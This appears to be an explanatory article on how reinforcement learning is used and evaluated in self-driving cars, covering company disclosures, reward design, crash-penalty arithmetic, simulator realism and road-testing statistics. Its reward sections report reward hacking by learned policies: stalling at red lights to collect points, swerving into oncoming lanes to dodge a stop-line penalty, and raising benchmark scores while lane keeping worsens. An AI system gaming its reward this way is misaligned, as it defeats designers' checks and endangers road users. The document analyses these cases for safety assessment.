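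Distillation makes it harder to say whether a car "uses RL", because the small model learns by imitating the large model's outputs. A carmaker could therefore sell a policy that was never trained against a reward but copies one that was. Such a policy may inherit some of the large model's skill at avoiding collisions, but it could also perform poorly in situations that the large model's examples do not cover, a usual weakness of imitation. NVIDIA's announcement does not name a production car that contains a distilled version.

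Wayve has the longest history with RL of the companies discussed here. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, led the 2018 lane-following experiment. Yet Claims Journal's account of Wayve's commercial system describes end-to-end learning and does not mention RL. Nissan plans to sell a van with the system in Japan by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the "most advanced" but said it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". That concern applies equally to a network trained purely by imitation, so a carmaker that rejects RL for being opaque would also have to reject most modern planners.

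A carmaker's research does not show what methods are used in the cars it sells, either. Xiaomi helped develop *MindDrive*, for example, but the published results come from the CARLA simulator.

### What the companies disclose

The table lists what each company or a report about it supports. "Unclear" means that these statements do not settle the point.

| System | What RL trains | Human supervises? | Separate safety check? | Weights change in service? | Source |
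|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD (Supervised) 14.3 | Driving network, as one stage of training | Yes | Unclear | No sign of it; Tesla ships new versions | Tesla's release notes, via Tessie |
| Momenta R6 | End-to-end driving model | Yes, driver assistance | Unclear | No sign of it; updates over the air | Momenta |
| Momenta R7 | Driving policy, inside a world model | Yes in driver assistance | Unclear | No sign of it | Momenta |
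| Pony.ai robotaxis | Driving policy, in a virtual environment | No | Unclear | No sign of it; retraining uses fleet data | Pony.ai, via AAP and ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International |
| Waymo robotaxis | Part of the safety check; role in the driving policy unclear | No | Yes | No sign of it | Waymo |
| Mobileye ACI | Driving policy, through self-play | Depends on the product | Yes | No; simulation does not run while driving | Mobileye and Schwiger |
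| NVIDIA Alpamayo 2 Super | Large model that smaller ones can copy | Depends on the carmaker | Depends on the carmaker | Depends on the carmaker | NVIDIA |
| Wayve | No role reported | Depends on the product | Unclear | No sign of it | Claims Journal |

Every entry about RL in the table relies on a company's own statements. The trade press repeats these statements, which confirms that the companies made them but adds no test results. This evidence is probably good enough for the narrow question of whether RL is used in training. The claims come from several competitors in three countries, they match published research, and Tesla's appears in its customer documentation, so they are unlikely to all be false. The old claim that industry does not use RL in training therefore no longer holds.

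The statements are much less useful for judging how important RL is. None of them specifies the reward. Tesla's notes refer to rewards for proactive safety without explaining what earns them, how large they are or how they trade off against delay. This matters because, as with the car behind the lorry, the size of a penalty can change which policy is best.

The companies also do not report how much of any improvement is due to RL. *RAD* and *MindDrive* both published results with and without it, and a company could run the same comparison on its own product. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla gives no baseline for its claim that version 15, its newest, has 25 times fewer critical interventions by drivers. If drivers of the previous version had to intervene every 400 miles, the new figure would be 10,000 miles, but if they had to intervene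 every 4,000, it would be 100,000. Even with a baseline, the claim would not separate the effect of RL from that of the other changes, which include a vision system trained on millions of internet videos.

RL could therefore be responsible for most of the recent progress in these cars or for very little of it. Industry may use little RL, in the sense that its cars still learn mainly by imitation, but no published figure for a production car confirms or refutes this.

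### Driving without a human or a separate check

A narrower version of the claim is that companies do not let a reward-trained policy drive by itself. This holds for Tesla's and Momenta's driver-assistance systems because a person has to supervise them. Mobileye's robotaxis have no human supervisor, but the company keeps safety-critical control under what it calls formal safety layers. Waymo has its onboard check, and it told Reuters that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale".

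Pony.ai is the most likely exception. It has removed the driver and says that RL trains the policy. It is unclear from its descriptions of PonyWorld whether a separate component can overrule that policy. Many engineers would consider such a component basic practice for a robotaxi, so its absence would be surprising. The same question applies to Tesla's robotaxis, which share a model with FSD, because the release notes do not describe any independent check on that model.

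No company has publicly documented a reward-trained policy that drives with neither a supervising human nor a separate check. This does not prove that no such car exists, because the companies that would know have described their training in more detail than their safeguards.

### Cars that change after they are sold

None of the companies in the table reports in-service learning, in which a car's driving network changes its own weights in response to rewards from real journeys, though several advertise features that can sound like it.

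Pony.ai calls PonyWorld 2.0 "self-improving". According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the system identifies where the policy is weak, directs the collection of more data on those situations, and concentrates training on the hardest cases. This could automate much of an engineer's work, but as described, it only speeds up production of the next version.

Momenta says that the Electra L7's abilities "evolve continuously" through over-the-air updates. Tesla collects difficult situations from customers' cars and asks drivers who take over to choose a reason on the screen. It may use those reasons in a later round of RL, though it does not state this in the release notes. Owners can let their cars install updates overnight. A car may then handle a junction differently the next morning, but the new behaviour comes from a version that Tesla built centrally.

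Version 15 of Tesla's FSD comes closer to learning from an individual owner. Nedelea reports that if a driver twice overrides the car's slowing for the same speed camera, the car saves that preference. FSD also uses an owner's parking history to help choose a space, and its navigation learns from the routes that other Teslas take near the start and end of a trip. These features change what a car does after it is sold, but saving a speed camera preference requires only a stored entry for that location, and a parking history can be one more input to a network whose weights stay fixed. Tesla has not said that either feature retrains the driving policy or uses a reward.

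The best-known car to have learned from reward on the road is still Wayve's experimental one from 2018. Companies readily advertise systems that improve themselves, so they have a commercial reason to announce any car sold to customers that can learn this way. None has done so since 2018, which is modest evidence that no such car is on sale.

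## Why is it hard to write a reward for good driving?

For the car behind a slow lorry, raising the crash penalty from 5,000 to 20,000 changed the best policy from overtaking to waiting. A real driving reward requires many choices like this, about comfort, traffic law and progress as well as crashes. Carmakers do not publish their reward functions, so most evidence about driving rewards comes from research.

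### What the weights commit the designer to

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts the terms in driving rewards into safety, comfort, progress and compliance with traffic rules. Designers usually give each term a weight and add them up:

$$R = w_1 \cdot \text{progress} - w_2 \cdot \text{discomfort} - w_3 \cdot \text{violations} - w_4 \cdot \text{collisions}$$

The weights work as exchange rates. If a collision has 1,000 times the weight of a kilometre travelled, one collision counts the same as 1,000 lost kilometres, whether or not the designer thought of it that way.

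Sisask and colleagues published the full list of reward terms for their Tartu policies. A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches, and waypoints are about five seconds of driving apart. At the highest weights, it loses 1 point for crossing a red light and 2 points for hitting another vehicle at 36 km/h. It also loses 0.01 points for every tenth of a second of harsh braking, acceleration or cornering. The penalty for running a red light therefore equals the penalty for ten seconds of harsh driving, or the reward for four waypoints.

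Lights in the Tartu simulator change at least every ten seconds, so a car gains little by running one. Real lights can stay red for a minute. On a long drive with waypoints always ahead, a car that waited 60 seconds would reach 12 fewer of them and lose 3 points, while the penalty for running the light is 1 point. The same reward weights would favour running the light, unless the risk of a crash outweighed the 2-point gain.

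The terms of a reward can be as hard to choose as their weights. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, imagine one taxi service that always drops passengers halfway and another that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. If the reward is proportional to distance covered, both services score the same, but most passengers would prefer the second. Breaking the law is also hard to score, because the penalties include fines, lost time and sometimes prison, which have no obvious common unit. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, the "speed limit" in the reward is the recorded human driver's top speed plus a tolerance, so a policy that takes the place of a speeding driver is allowed to speed.

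Some designers multiply terms instead of adding them all. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, examine the score used by NAVSIM, a driving benchmark that several teams now also use as a training reward:

$$\text{score} = N \times D \times \frac{5P + 5T + 2C}{12}$$

$N$ is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and $D$ is 0 if it leaves the road. Otherwise each is normally 1. $P$, $T$ and $C$ measure progress, time to collision and comfort. Failing on comfort lowers the score as much as losing 40% of the available progress. Multiplying by $N$ ensures that no amount of progress can make up for a collision, which adding the terms could not guarantee. But the score is 0 whether the car hits someone at 5 km/h or at 100 km/h, so once a collision is unavoidable, braking does not improve the policy's score.

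### The price of a crash

Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points per crash. A policy that crashes every 101 km earns 101 − 100 = 1 point over that distance, so it scores higher than a parked car, which earns 0. Yet it crashes about 8,200 times as often as the average US driver, who has one police-reported crash every 829,000 km. The penalty would have to be 829,000 points for a car that crashes as often as this driver to break even with a parked one.

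Knox and colleagues turned this arithmetic into checks that anyone can do on paper. The simplest compares a drive that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. On a 10 km trip, the reward above gives 5 − 100 = −95 for the crash and 0 for staying parked, so it passes by scoring the crash lower. A second check finds the crash rate at which driving and parking score the same. Here 9.5 successful trips make up for one crash, so the break-even rate is one crash every 100 km, which is clearly too often.

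The review covered 19 papers on RL for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and examined ten in depth. Nine of the ten gave enough information to run the checks. In seven of the nine, the drive that crashed halfway scored higher than the parked car. All nine failed the second check. Even the strictest reward would have allowed a policy to crash 2,000 times as often as legally drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans are estimated to. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

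The papers date from 2020 or earlier, but some newer rewards have similar break-even points. *MindDrive* gives +1 for arriving and −1 for a collision. If a parked car scores 0, any policy that completes more than half its trips scores higher by driving than by staying parked. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives 100 points for completing a route, and a collision ends the drive and deducts 1 point, so a car that crashes halfway earns 49 points.

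Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept this penalty small because an untrained policy crashes constantly, and with a large penalty it would learn not to move at all. In their design, the main deterrent is that a crash forfeits the reward for the rest of the route. This works well when the car could otherwise finish the route, but less well when it could only wait. With a crash penalty of 1 point, a car stuck behind an obstruction with 50 points still ahead would gain on average by trying to squeeze past, even with a 90% chance of crashing (0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 1 = 4.1).

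A policy can be safer than its reward requires, so a failed check does not prove that the policy drives dangerously. Knox and colleagues also suggest ways to use a realistic penalty without teaching an untrained policy to stay still. A developer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value during training. Many developers now take the first approach by adding RL after imitation learning.

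### Why a bigger penalty makes learning harder

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that a realistic crash penalty causes a statistical problem as well. Their argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that a manoeuvre such as overtaking ends in a crash with probability $p$, for a return of $-r$. Otherwise the return is between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre went.
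2. Crashes lower the average return by $pr$. If $pr$ is much less than 1, a reckless policy that completes more manoeuvres can outscore a careful one. The penalty $r$ must therefore be at least of order $1/p$.
3. The variance of the return, which measures how widely individual results scatter, is approximately $pr^2$. With $r = 1/p$, the variance is about $1/p$.
4. RL estimates the average return, and how to improve it, from a sample of episodes. The typical error in an average over $n$ episodes is $\sqrt{\text{variance}/n}$, so rarer crashes require more episodes.

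If $p$ is one in a million, the penalty and the variance are both a million. To estimate the average return to within about 0.1, the learner needs 1,000,000 / 0.1² = 100 million episodes. It sees one crash per million episodes on average, and in any batch without a crash, the policy looks perfectly safe.

Developers often reduce this kind of noise by subtracting an estimate of the average return from each result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this would not be enough, because the estimate would have the same high variance.

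Faster simulators have weakened the argument somewhat. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied a manoeuvre in which cars merge from both sides of a road. It takes about 25 seconds and 400 metres, so one crash per million merges is one per 400,000 km, or about twice the US average rate. An estimate from a hundred million merges would take 79 years of simulated driving, and Apple's self-play policy trained for 9,500. But each estimate applies to only one policy, and training changes the policy repeatedly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also had a stricter target in mind, one crash per billion merges. At that rate, one estimate would take 79,000 years.

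The problem therefore gets worse as the policy improves. An early policy that crashes in one episode out of ten produces plenty of crashes to train on, but a policy nearly as safe as a human produces almost none, at the stage when the remaining crashes matter most. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard safety limits should sit outside the learned part of the system, and Shashua's company, Mobileye, still uses this arrangement.

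### Making rare crashes less rare

The argument assumes that the learner samples ordinary driving and learns about danger only from crashes. Developers can change both of these conditions.

Researchers can train a policy on dangerous scenes far more often than such scenes occur on the road. *RAD* does this by selecting clips of dense, risky traffic. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) draws its scenes from supervised driving, in which an expert watches the policy drive and takes over when necessary. The researchers rebuild those moments in simulation for the policy to practise. However, a policy trained mostly on emergencies may become too timid, because it learned in a world much more dangerous than the real one.

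Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each result by its scene's real-world frequency divided by its frequency in training. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is dangerous and 1% of dangerous scenes end in a crash, for an overall crash rate of one in a million. If half the training scenes are dangerous, each of their results gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A crash then counts as 200 instead of a million, and it happens once in 200 episodes.

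Developers can also penalise near misses, such as passing too close to another car, so that the policy gets feedback long before it crashes. If near misses are 1,000 times as common as crashes, the penalty for each one can be a thousandth of the crash penalty.

| What the learner samples | Chance of a penalty per episode | Size of the penalty | Variance | Episodes for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
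| Ordinary driving, crashes only | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 million |
| Half dangerous scenes, with importance weighting | 1 in 200 | 200 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Ordinary driving, near misses | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

These savings are large enough to answer most of the 2016 argument, but they depend on assumptions that are hard to check. Importance weighting requires the developer to know which scenes are dangerous and how common they are. If dangerous scenes are ten times as common as the developer believes, the crash penalty is effectively ten times too small. A danger nobody has thought of remains as rare in training as on the road.

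Designers who penalize near misses assume that fewer near misses mean fewer crashes. That may be true of human drivers but not of a policy trained specifically to reduce near misses. Knox and colleagues classify rewards for how to drive, rather than for what the drive achieves, as reward shaping, and found it in 13 of the 19 papers. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined in depth came with such a guarantee.

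### Scoring well by driving badly

Reward hacking means scoring well through behaviour that the designers did not want. Knox and colleagues think the term unfairly implies that the learner is at fault, when it is correctly maximising a flawed reward. Jaeger and colleagues found a clear case in Roach, a popular research planner for the CARLA simulator. Its reward includes points for driving at the right speed, which is zero at a red light, so a car earns points continuously while it is stopped there. Lights in CARLA are red for much longer than green, so some policies learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red.

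This eventually stopped in most training runs, but the finished policy still slowed down as it approached green lights. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that it slowed down so that it would reach the light when it was next red. Their own reward removes this incentive because a car can earn at most 100 points per route, and only by moving along it.

Sisask and colleagues found another case in Tartu. Their reward penalised a car for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line only spanned the lane entering the junction. Some cars learned to drive around it by swinging into the oncoming lane. The team inspected 110 red-light violations and found that about 16% were of this kind. Most of the others arose because CARLA and the training simulator defined a violation differently. The team suggests an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red.

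A fix can also create a new problem. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a penalty applied at stop lines made cars stop too early. When the researchers loosened its thresholds, the cars avoided the penalty while breaking traffic rules. The researchers then placed an invisible vehicle at the stop line whenever the light was red or yellow, so the policy only had to avoid hitting it. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a small reward for keeping to the right-hand lane because the car would otherwise keep switching between two safe lanes.

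These cases are easy to spot because the driving looks odd. Zhu and colleagues, from Toyota InfoTech Labs and the University of North Texas, looked for less obvious ones in planners released by other teams. They began with the NAVSIM score, which gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. They built 42 pairs of paths that were nearly identical except that one path in each pair went the wrong way for an average of almost nine metres. The average difference in score was 0.00002.

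Zhu and colleagues then compared planners before and after RL. The score for the smaller version of a planner called ReCogDrive rose from 0.863 to 0.905, but its lane-keeping score fell from 0.860 to 0.802, it drove in the correct direction slightly less often, and its planned paths became more than three times as jittery. Several other planners showed a similar pattern. However, one called NoRD did better on its score and on almost every other measure, so a gap in the reward does not always lead to worse driving.

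Adding the missing terms to the score helps to expose the problem. A newer version of the benchmark also scores direction, lane keeping and whether successive plans agree. On that version, ReCogDrive's gain disappeared but NoRD's did not. ReCogDrive had trained on the old score, however, so this does not show how it would perform if trained on the new one. Someone also has to think of each missing term. The gains also depended on the controller that turned the plans into motion. For three planners, including both versions of ReCogDrive, RL raised the score with one type of controller and lowered it with another.

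### Tuning by trial and error

Designers find many of these faults by watching the policy drive, then adjust the reward. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers in depth. Eight of the research teams described how they had chosen their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. This is still common. The stop-line researchers, for example, chose their reward values through "empirical fine-tuning". Fu and colleagues added *MindDrive*'s penalties one at a time and found that a penalty for ignoring stop signs improved the overall results, while another made overtaking worse because it sent conflicting signals.

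Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned this way may only suit the training set-up in which the designer tested it. Roach's reward is an example. It produced a driving score of 34 with batches of 256 examples, but when Jaeger and colleagues increased the batch size to 1,024 without changing the reward, the score fell to 2 because the car learned not to drive on many routes. Their simpler reward scored 21 with batches of 256 and 38 with batches of 1,024. With much more training, a version of the policy trained with this simpler reward reached 64.

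Designers can also train with many different weights and choose among them afterwards. Apple's team did this with random weights, and Sisask and colleagues later did the same. In the Tartu simulations, cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty beyond a quarter of its maximum made no difference. The designer still has to choose a range of weights for training and one set for the car on the road. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* similarly says that the method moves the design effort from choosing the weights to choosing their distribution.

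### What an assessor can check

*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) treats the choice of reward as part of a system's safety argument. A reward that is too protective leaves the system with little benefit, while one that is too liberal increases the risk. An assessor can at least read a hand-written reward, work out its break-even crash rate in a few minutes, and ask the developer to justify that rate.

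Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money, which would make this easier still. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so an assessor could compare a developer's penalty for a fatal crash with that figure. Some terms, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late, would remain hard to price.

Besides the weights, the assessor would need to know the discount factor, the length of a time step and the events that end an episode, because these all affect which policy is best. Only one of the ten papers stated all of them together with the reward. It would also help to know how the reward affected what the policy attends to. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compared policies that differed only in their rewards and found that the attention they gave to the planned route varied by a factor of two. Such measurements can suggest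 where to test, although a network can attend to a cyclist and still respond badly.

### Learning the reward from people

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain recordings of human driving. The designer doesn't have to set the weights by hand, and an assessor can ask whose driving the developer used. But Knox and colleagues note that these methods traditionally learn only the weights, so the designer still has to choose the terms. A neural network can learn the terms too, but then nobody can read the reward. The recordings also contain so few crashes that they give little information about how large the crash penalty should be.

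A small amount of human driving data can supplement a hand-written reward. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), self-play policies trained on 100 maps caused a collision in 28.9% of tests with a standard type of simulated driver. Adding 30 minutes of human driving, short enough for an assessor to watch in full, cut this to 16.8%, while adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%. Using more maps helped much more, with a rate of 3.2% for 10,000 maps and no human data.

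Preference labels ask less of people, who only have to say which of two drives is better. A common method then fits a reward so that the probability of preferring drive A to drive B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

The formula predicts that 88% of people will prefer A if it scores 2 points more than B, and 99.995% if it scores 10 points more. Nearly everyone prefers a drive without a crash, so the labels fit a crash penalty of 10 about as well as a penalty of a million. By the arithmetic above, those two penalties produce very different drivers. To tell the penalties apart, a developer would have to ask people about risks, for example how many minutes of delay they would accept to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a crash.

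Human preferences are better suited to matters of taste, such as driving style. *DriveDPO* (2025) criticises an earlier preference-based method, TrajHF, for tuning style without explicitly considering safety. A policy can also exploit human ratings. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a benchmark built on human ratings of possible paths for the car. The benchmark checks a planned path only at three and five seconds, so the path can wander in between without losing points. The paper's training method prevents this by checking the path every second.

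*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) combines human preferences with a hand-written reward. People compare drives by a policy trained on that reward with drives by a trusted reference policy, and the method corrects the reward only where it scored bad behaviour too highly. The corrected reward may be the easiest of the learned rewards to audit, since an assessor can read the hand-written part and examine the corrections separately.

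A learned critic is a model that grades driving directly, unlike the "critic" network in many RL methods, which estimates the return. The Waymo Critic looks for undesirable behaviour in simulation and in the millions of miles that Waymo's cars drive each week. According to Waymo, it covers safety, traffic law, smoothness and comfort, and without a good critic the driving system risks "grading its own homework". A critic can review far more driving than people can, and it may catch problems that no one wrote a rule for. But it has no list of reward weights from which an assessor could calculate its break-even crash rate. The assessor would have to test it, for example by giving it pairs of drives in which one is obviously better, or by checking how often it misses faults that human reviewers find.

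Waymo does not say whether it also uses the critic's grades as a training reward. If it does, the driving system could learn to earn high grades while driving badly in ways the critic misses, and high grades would be weaker evidence of good driving. An assessor would then need a second source of grades, such as human reviewers or a separate critic, that the developer had never used in training.

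## How much can simulation and road testing show?

A high score from a formula or a critic applies only to the driving it evaluates, and most of that driving is simulated. Waymo's critic, for example, evaluates tens of billions of simulated miles. How much good simulation results show depends on how closely the simulator matches the road, and real miles accumulate too slowly to answer every question the simulator leaves open.

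Exploration takes place in simulation mainly because it involves crashing, and *RAD* cites the cost of practice on real roads as another reason. Simulation is also faster. A thousand real cars driving day and night at 40 km/h would need four and a half years to cover the distance that Apple's self-play policy drove in under ten days. A simulator can restart the same scene with one detail changed, which is impossible on a real road.

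### What each kind of simulator gets wrong

The simplest simulators, including those used for *RAD* and *V-Max*, replay recorded traffic. The replayed cars never brake for the policy's car, so the policy learns to keep pace with the recorded driver. It can also learn the opposite error, that gaps open however it drives. If an oncoming driver in the recording stopped to let the car turn left, that driver stops again no matter how aggressively the policy approaches.

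Reactive traffic models remove this problem by giving the other road users their own policy, either hand-written or learned. NVIDIA's AlpaGym, for example, includes a learned traffic model whose vehicles respond to the car in training. The errors are then in how these road users respond. Simulated drivers might always brake in time, for example. Such errors are harder to notice than a replayed car driving through an obstacle, because each reaction looks reasonable on its own.

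Neither method produces camera images by itself, so *RAD* renders them with 3D Gaussian splatting, using a separate reconstruction for each recorded clip. The images are good near the path the human driver took in the recording and get worse further away. Gao and colleagues end an episode as soon as the car collides, strays too far from that path or points too far away from it, because the images after that are usually too noisy to learn from. As a result, the policy practises only small recoveries and never learns what to do in the seconds after a first impact.

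The car's own movement is also simplified. *RAD* uses a "bicycle" model, which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. If $v$ is the speed, $L$ the distance between the axles and $\delta$ the steering angle, the heading $\psi$ changes in each time step $\Delta t$ by

$$\Delta\psi = \frac{v}{L}\tan(\delta)\,\Delta t.$$

The equation has no term for mass, tyre grip or a wet road. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with axles 2.8 metres apart and the wheels turned by 10 degrees, it gives a turning rate of 72 degrees per second. That implies a sideways acceleration of about 25 m/s², or 2.6 times gravity, while ordinary tyres on a dry road can manage roughly 1 times gravity. A policy could therefore learn to avoid collisions with a swerve that would make a real car skid. The *RAD* policy may be unable to make such a swerve because it chooses from a limited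 set of half-second movements.

In a generative world model, such as the one Momenta uses for R7, other drivers can in principle react to the car, and the model can generate images for wherever the car goes. However, the model is trained on recordings that contain very few collisions, so it has had little data on what happens in the situations RL is meant to train for. For instance, it might show two cars passing each other when they should collide. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes world models as promising for reproducing human behaviour over long periods, but says that the problem still needs research.

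Training selects for these errors, so a policy does not find them only by chance. Suppose that 100 manoeuvres are equally good in reality, and that the simulator misjudges the value of each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The learner will choose the manoeuvre with the highest simulated value, which will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average. With 10,000 manoeuvres, the average overrating rises to almost 3.9 points. More thorough training can therefore widen the gap between the simulated score and the real one.

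Developers can reduce the effect by varying the simulator during training, for example by changing the tyre grip, camera noise and other drivers' reaction times between episodes. A trick that works only with perfect grip then stops improving the policy's total reward. This helps with errors in the conditions the developer thought to vary, but it may make the policy more cautious than it needs to be.

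### Measuring the gap

The most direct test is to run the same policy in the same situation in a simulator and on a track, then compare its behavior. Liu and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, checked two parts of the problem separately.

The researchers first checked their simulated traffic, which they built from recordings of human driving. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records from 2016 to 2021, and the mix of crash types was close to Ann Arbor's. The researchers designed the traffic model to reproduce real crash statistics, so this close match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They had no real measurements to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times. The comparison also covers only people driving among other people, and they may behave differently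 around a driverless car.

The researchers then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and in a real Lincoln on the university's test track. The track was empty, and a computer simulated the other traffic. They saw similar kinds of crashes in both settings but did not publish a crash rate for the track to compare with the simulated one. In both settings they gave the software the exact positions of the other vehicles, so the comparison covers planning and control but not perception. They name simulated sensor data and human behaviour as the two main sources of the remaining gap between simulation and reality.

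A cheaper check is to test the policy in a different simulator from the one it trained in. Valeo's policy had a completion rate about eight percentage points lower on nuPlan scenarios when it trained on Waymo's recordings instead of nuPlan's. A policy this sensitive to its training recordings will probably perform somewhat worse on the road too. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because two simulators can share the same mistake.

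Regulators require evidence about the simulator itself. UN Regulation No 171, which covers driver assistance, accepts simulation only if the manufacturer shows that its tools are credible. Credibility depends on what the tools can represent, how accurately they reproduce measured data, whether their code and inputs are sound, whether the people running them are competent, and whether the tools suit the particular use.

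Accuracy is the hardest of these to establish for a reward-trained policy. A manufacturer can show that its simulator reproduces hundreds of ordinary braking and lane-change tests, but the policy may earn its best scores with manoeuvres that no test driver tried. An assessor could ask the manufacturer to find the simulated manoeuvres that contribute most to the policy's score and repeat them on a track. The manufacturer would need to do this again after retraining, because the new policy may depend on different parts of the simulator.

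### How many clean miles are enough?

Real miles avoid the problem of realism but raise a statistical one. Suppose that a car has a probability $p$ of failing in any given mile, and that the miles are independent. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which is very close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

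$$e^{-pn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statistical rule of three, a million miles without a failure makes a failure rate above three per million miles implausible, but does not rule out a rate of two per million.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to deaths on US roads. The rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) noted that no known fleet was that large at the time. Google's fleet, later Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

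The required mileage has barely changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which requires a test of 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 303 million, because it takes more miles to show that a system matches a lower human death rate.

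These distances are minimums because they assume no deaths. After one death, the 95% bound is $4.74/n$ instead of $3/n$, and the fleet needs 431 million miles at the 2025 rate. Even a fleet with a death rate 80% below the human one would average 0.6 deaths in 272 million miles, so it would have only a 55% chance of driving that far without one.

Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate, or to show that it is better than human drivers. If $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda$ is the fleet's true rate, the distance needed to show an improvement with 95% confidence is

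$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda}\right)^2.$$

The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, halving that difference roughly quadruples the distance. Showing a 20% lower death rate takes 11 billion miles, and a 5% lower rate takes 215 billion.

| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
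|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than this, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Engineering standards can be stricter still. For functions in continuous use, the SIL 4 range runs from 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour (one in a billion hours) up to 10⁻⁸. Demonstrating even the looser limit of 10⁻⁸ requires about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a dangerous failure, which is 34,000 years of driving, or 7.5 billion miles at 25 mph. At the same speed, the US death rate is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 27 times the limit. The two rates count different things, since many dangerous failures do not kill anyone, but the comparison explains why nobody proposes to demonstrate such a limit by test driving alone.

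### What Waymo's miles establish

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to its public safety dashboard. That is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but the calculation applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and the dashboard combines fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes.

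The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for one fleet. It counts a death in a two-car crash once, over the miles of both cars, while the same death would count in full against a robotaxi company's miles alone. Location matters even more. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that on surface streets, human drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. The national average is about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's. To show that it matches local drivers, a fleet in Boston would therefore need about three times as many miles without a death as the national figure suggests.

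Waymo has driven many times the distance needed to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), covers 127 million miles up to September 2025. Waymo's researchers matched the human benchmark to the places and hours in which the company's cars drive, because robotaxis are busy at night and human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are about two to six times the average. Matching raised the benchmark by 41% to 71%, depending on the type of outcome.

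| Analysis | Driverless miles | Crashes with any injury | Airbag deployments | Serious or fatal injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | 82% lower (77–88%) | 86% lower (80–93%) | 90% lower (78–100%) |
| Waymo's dashboard | 271.3 million | 82% lower | 82% lower | 95% lower |
| IIHS | about 50 million | 81% lower | – | – |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The dashboard adjusts for location but not for time of day, so its figures are not a direct continuation of the peer-reviewed ones.

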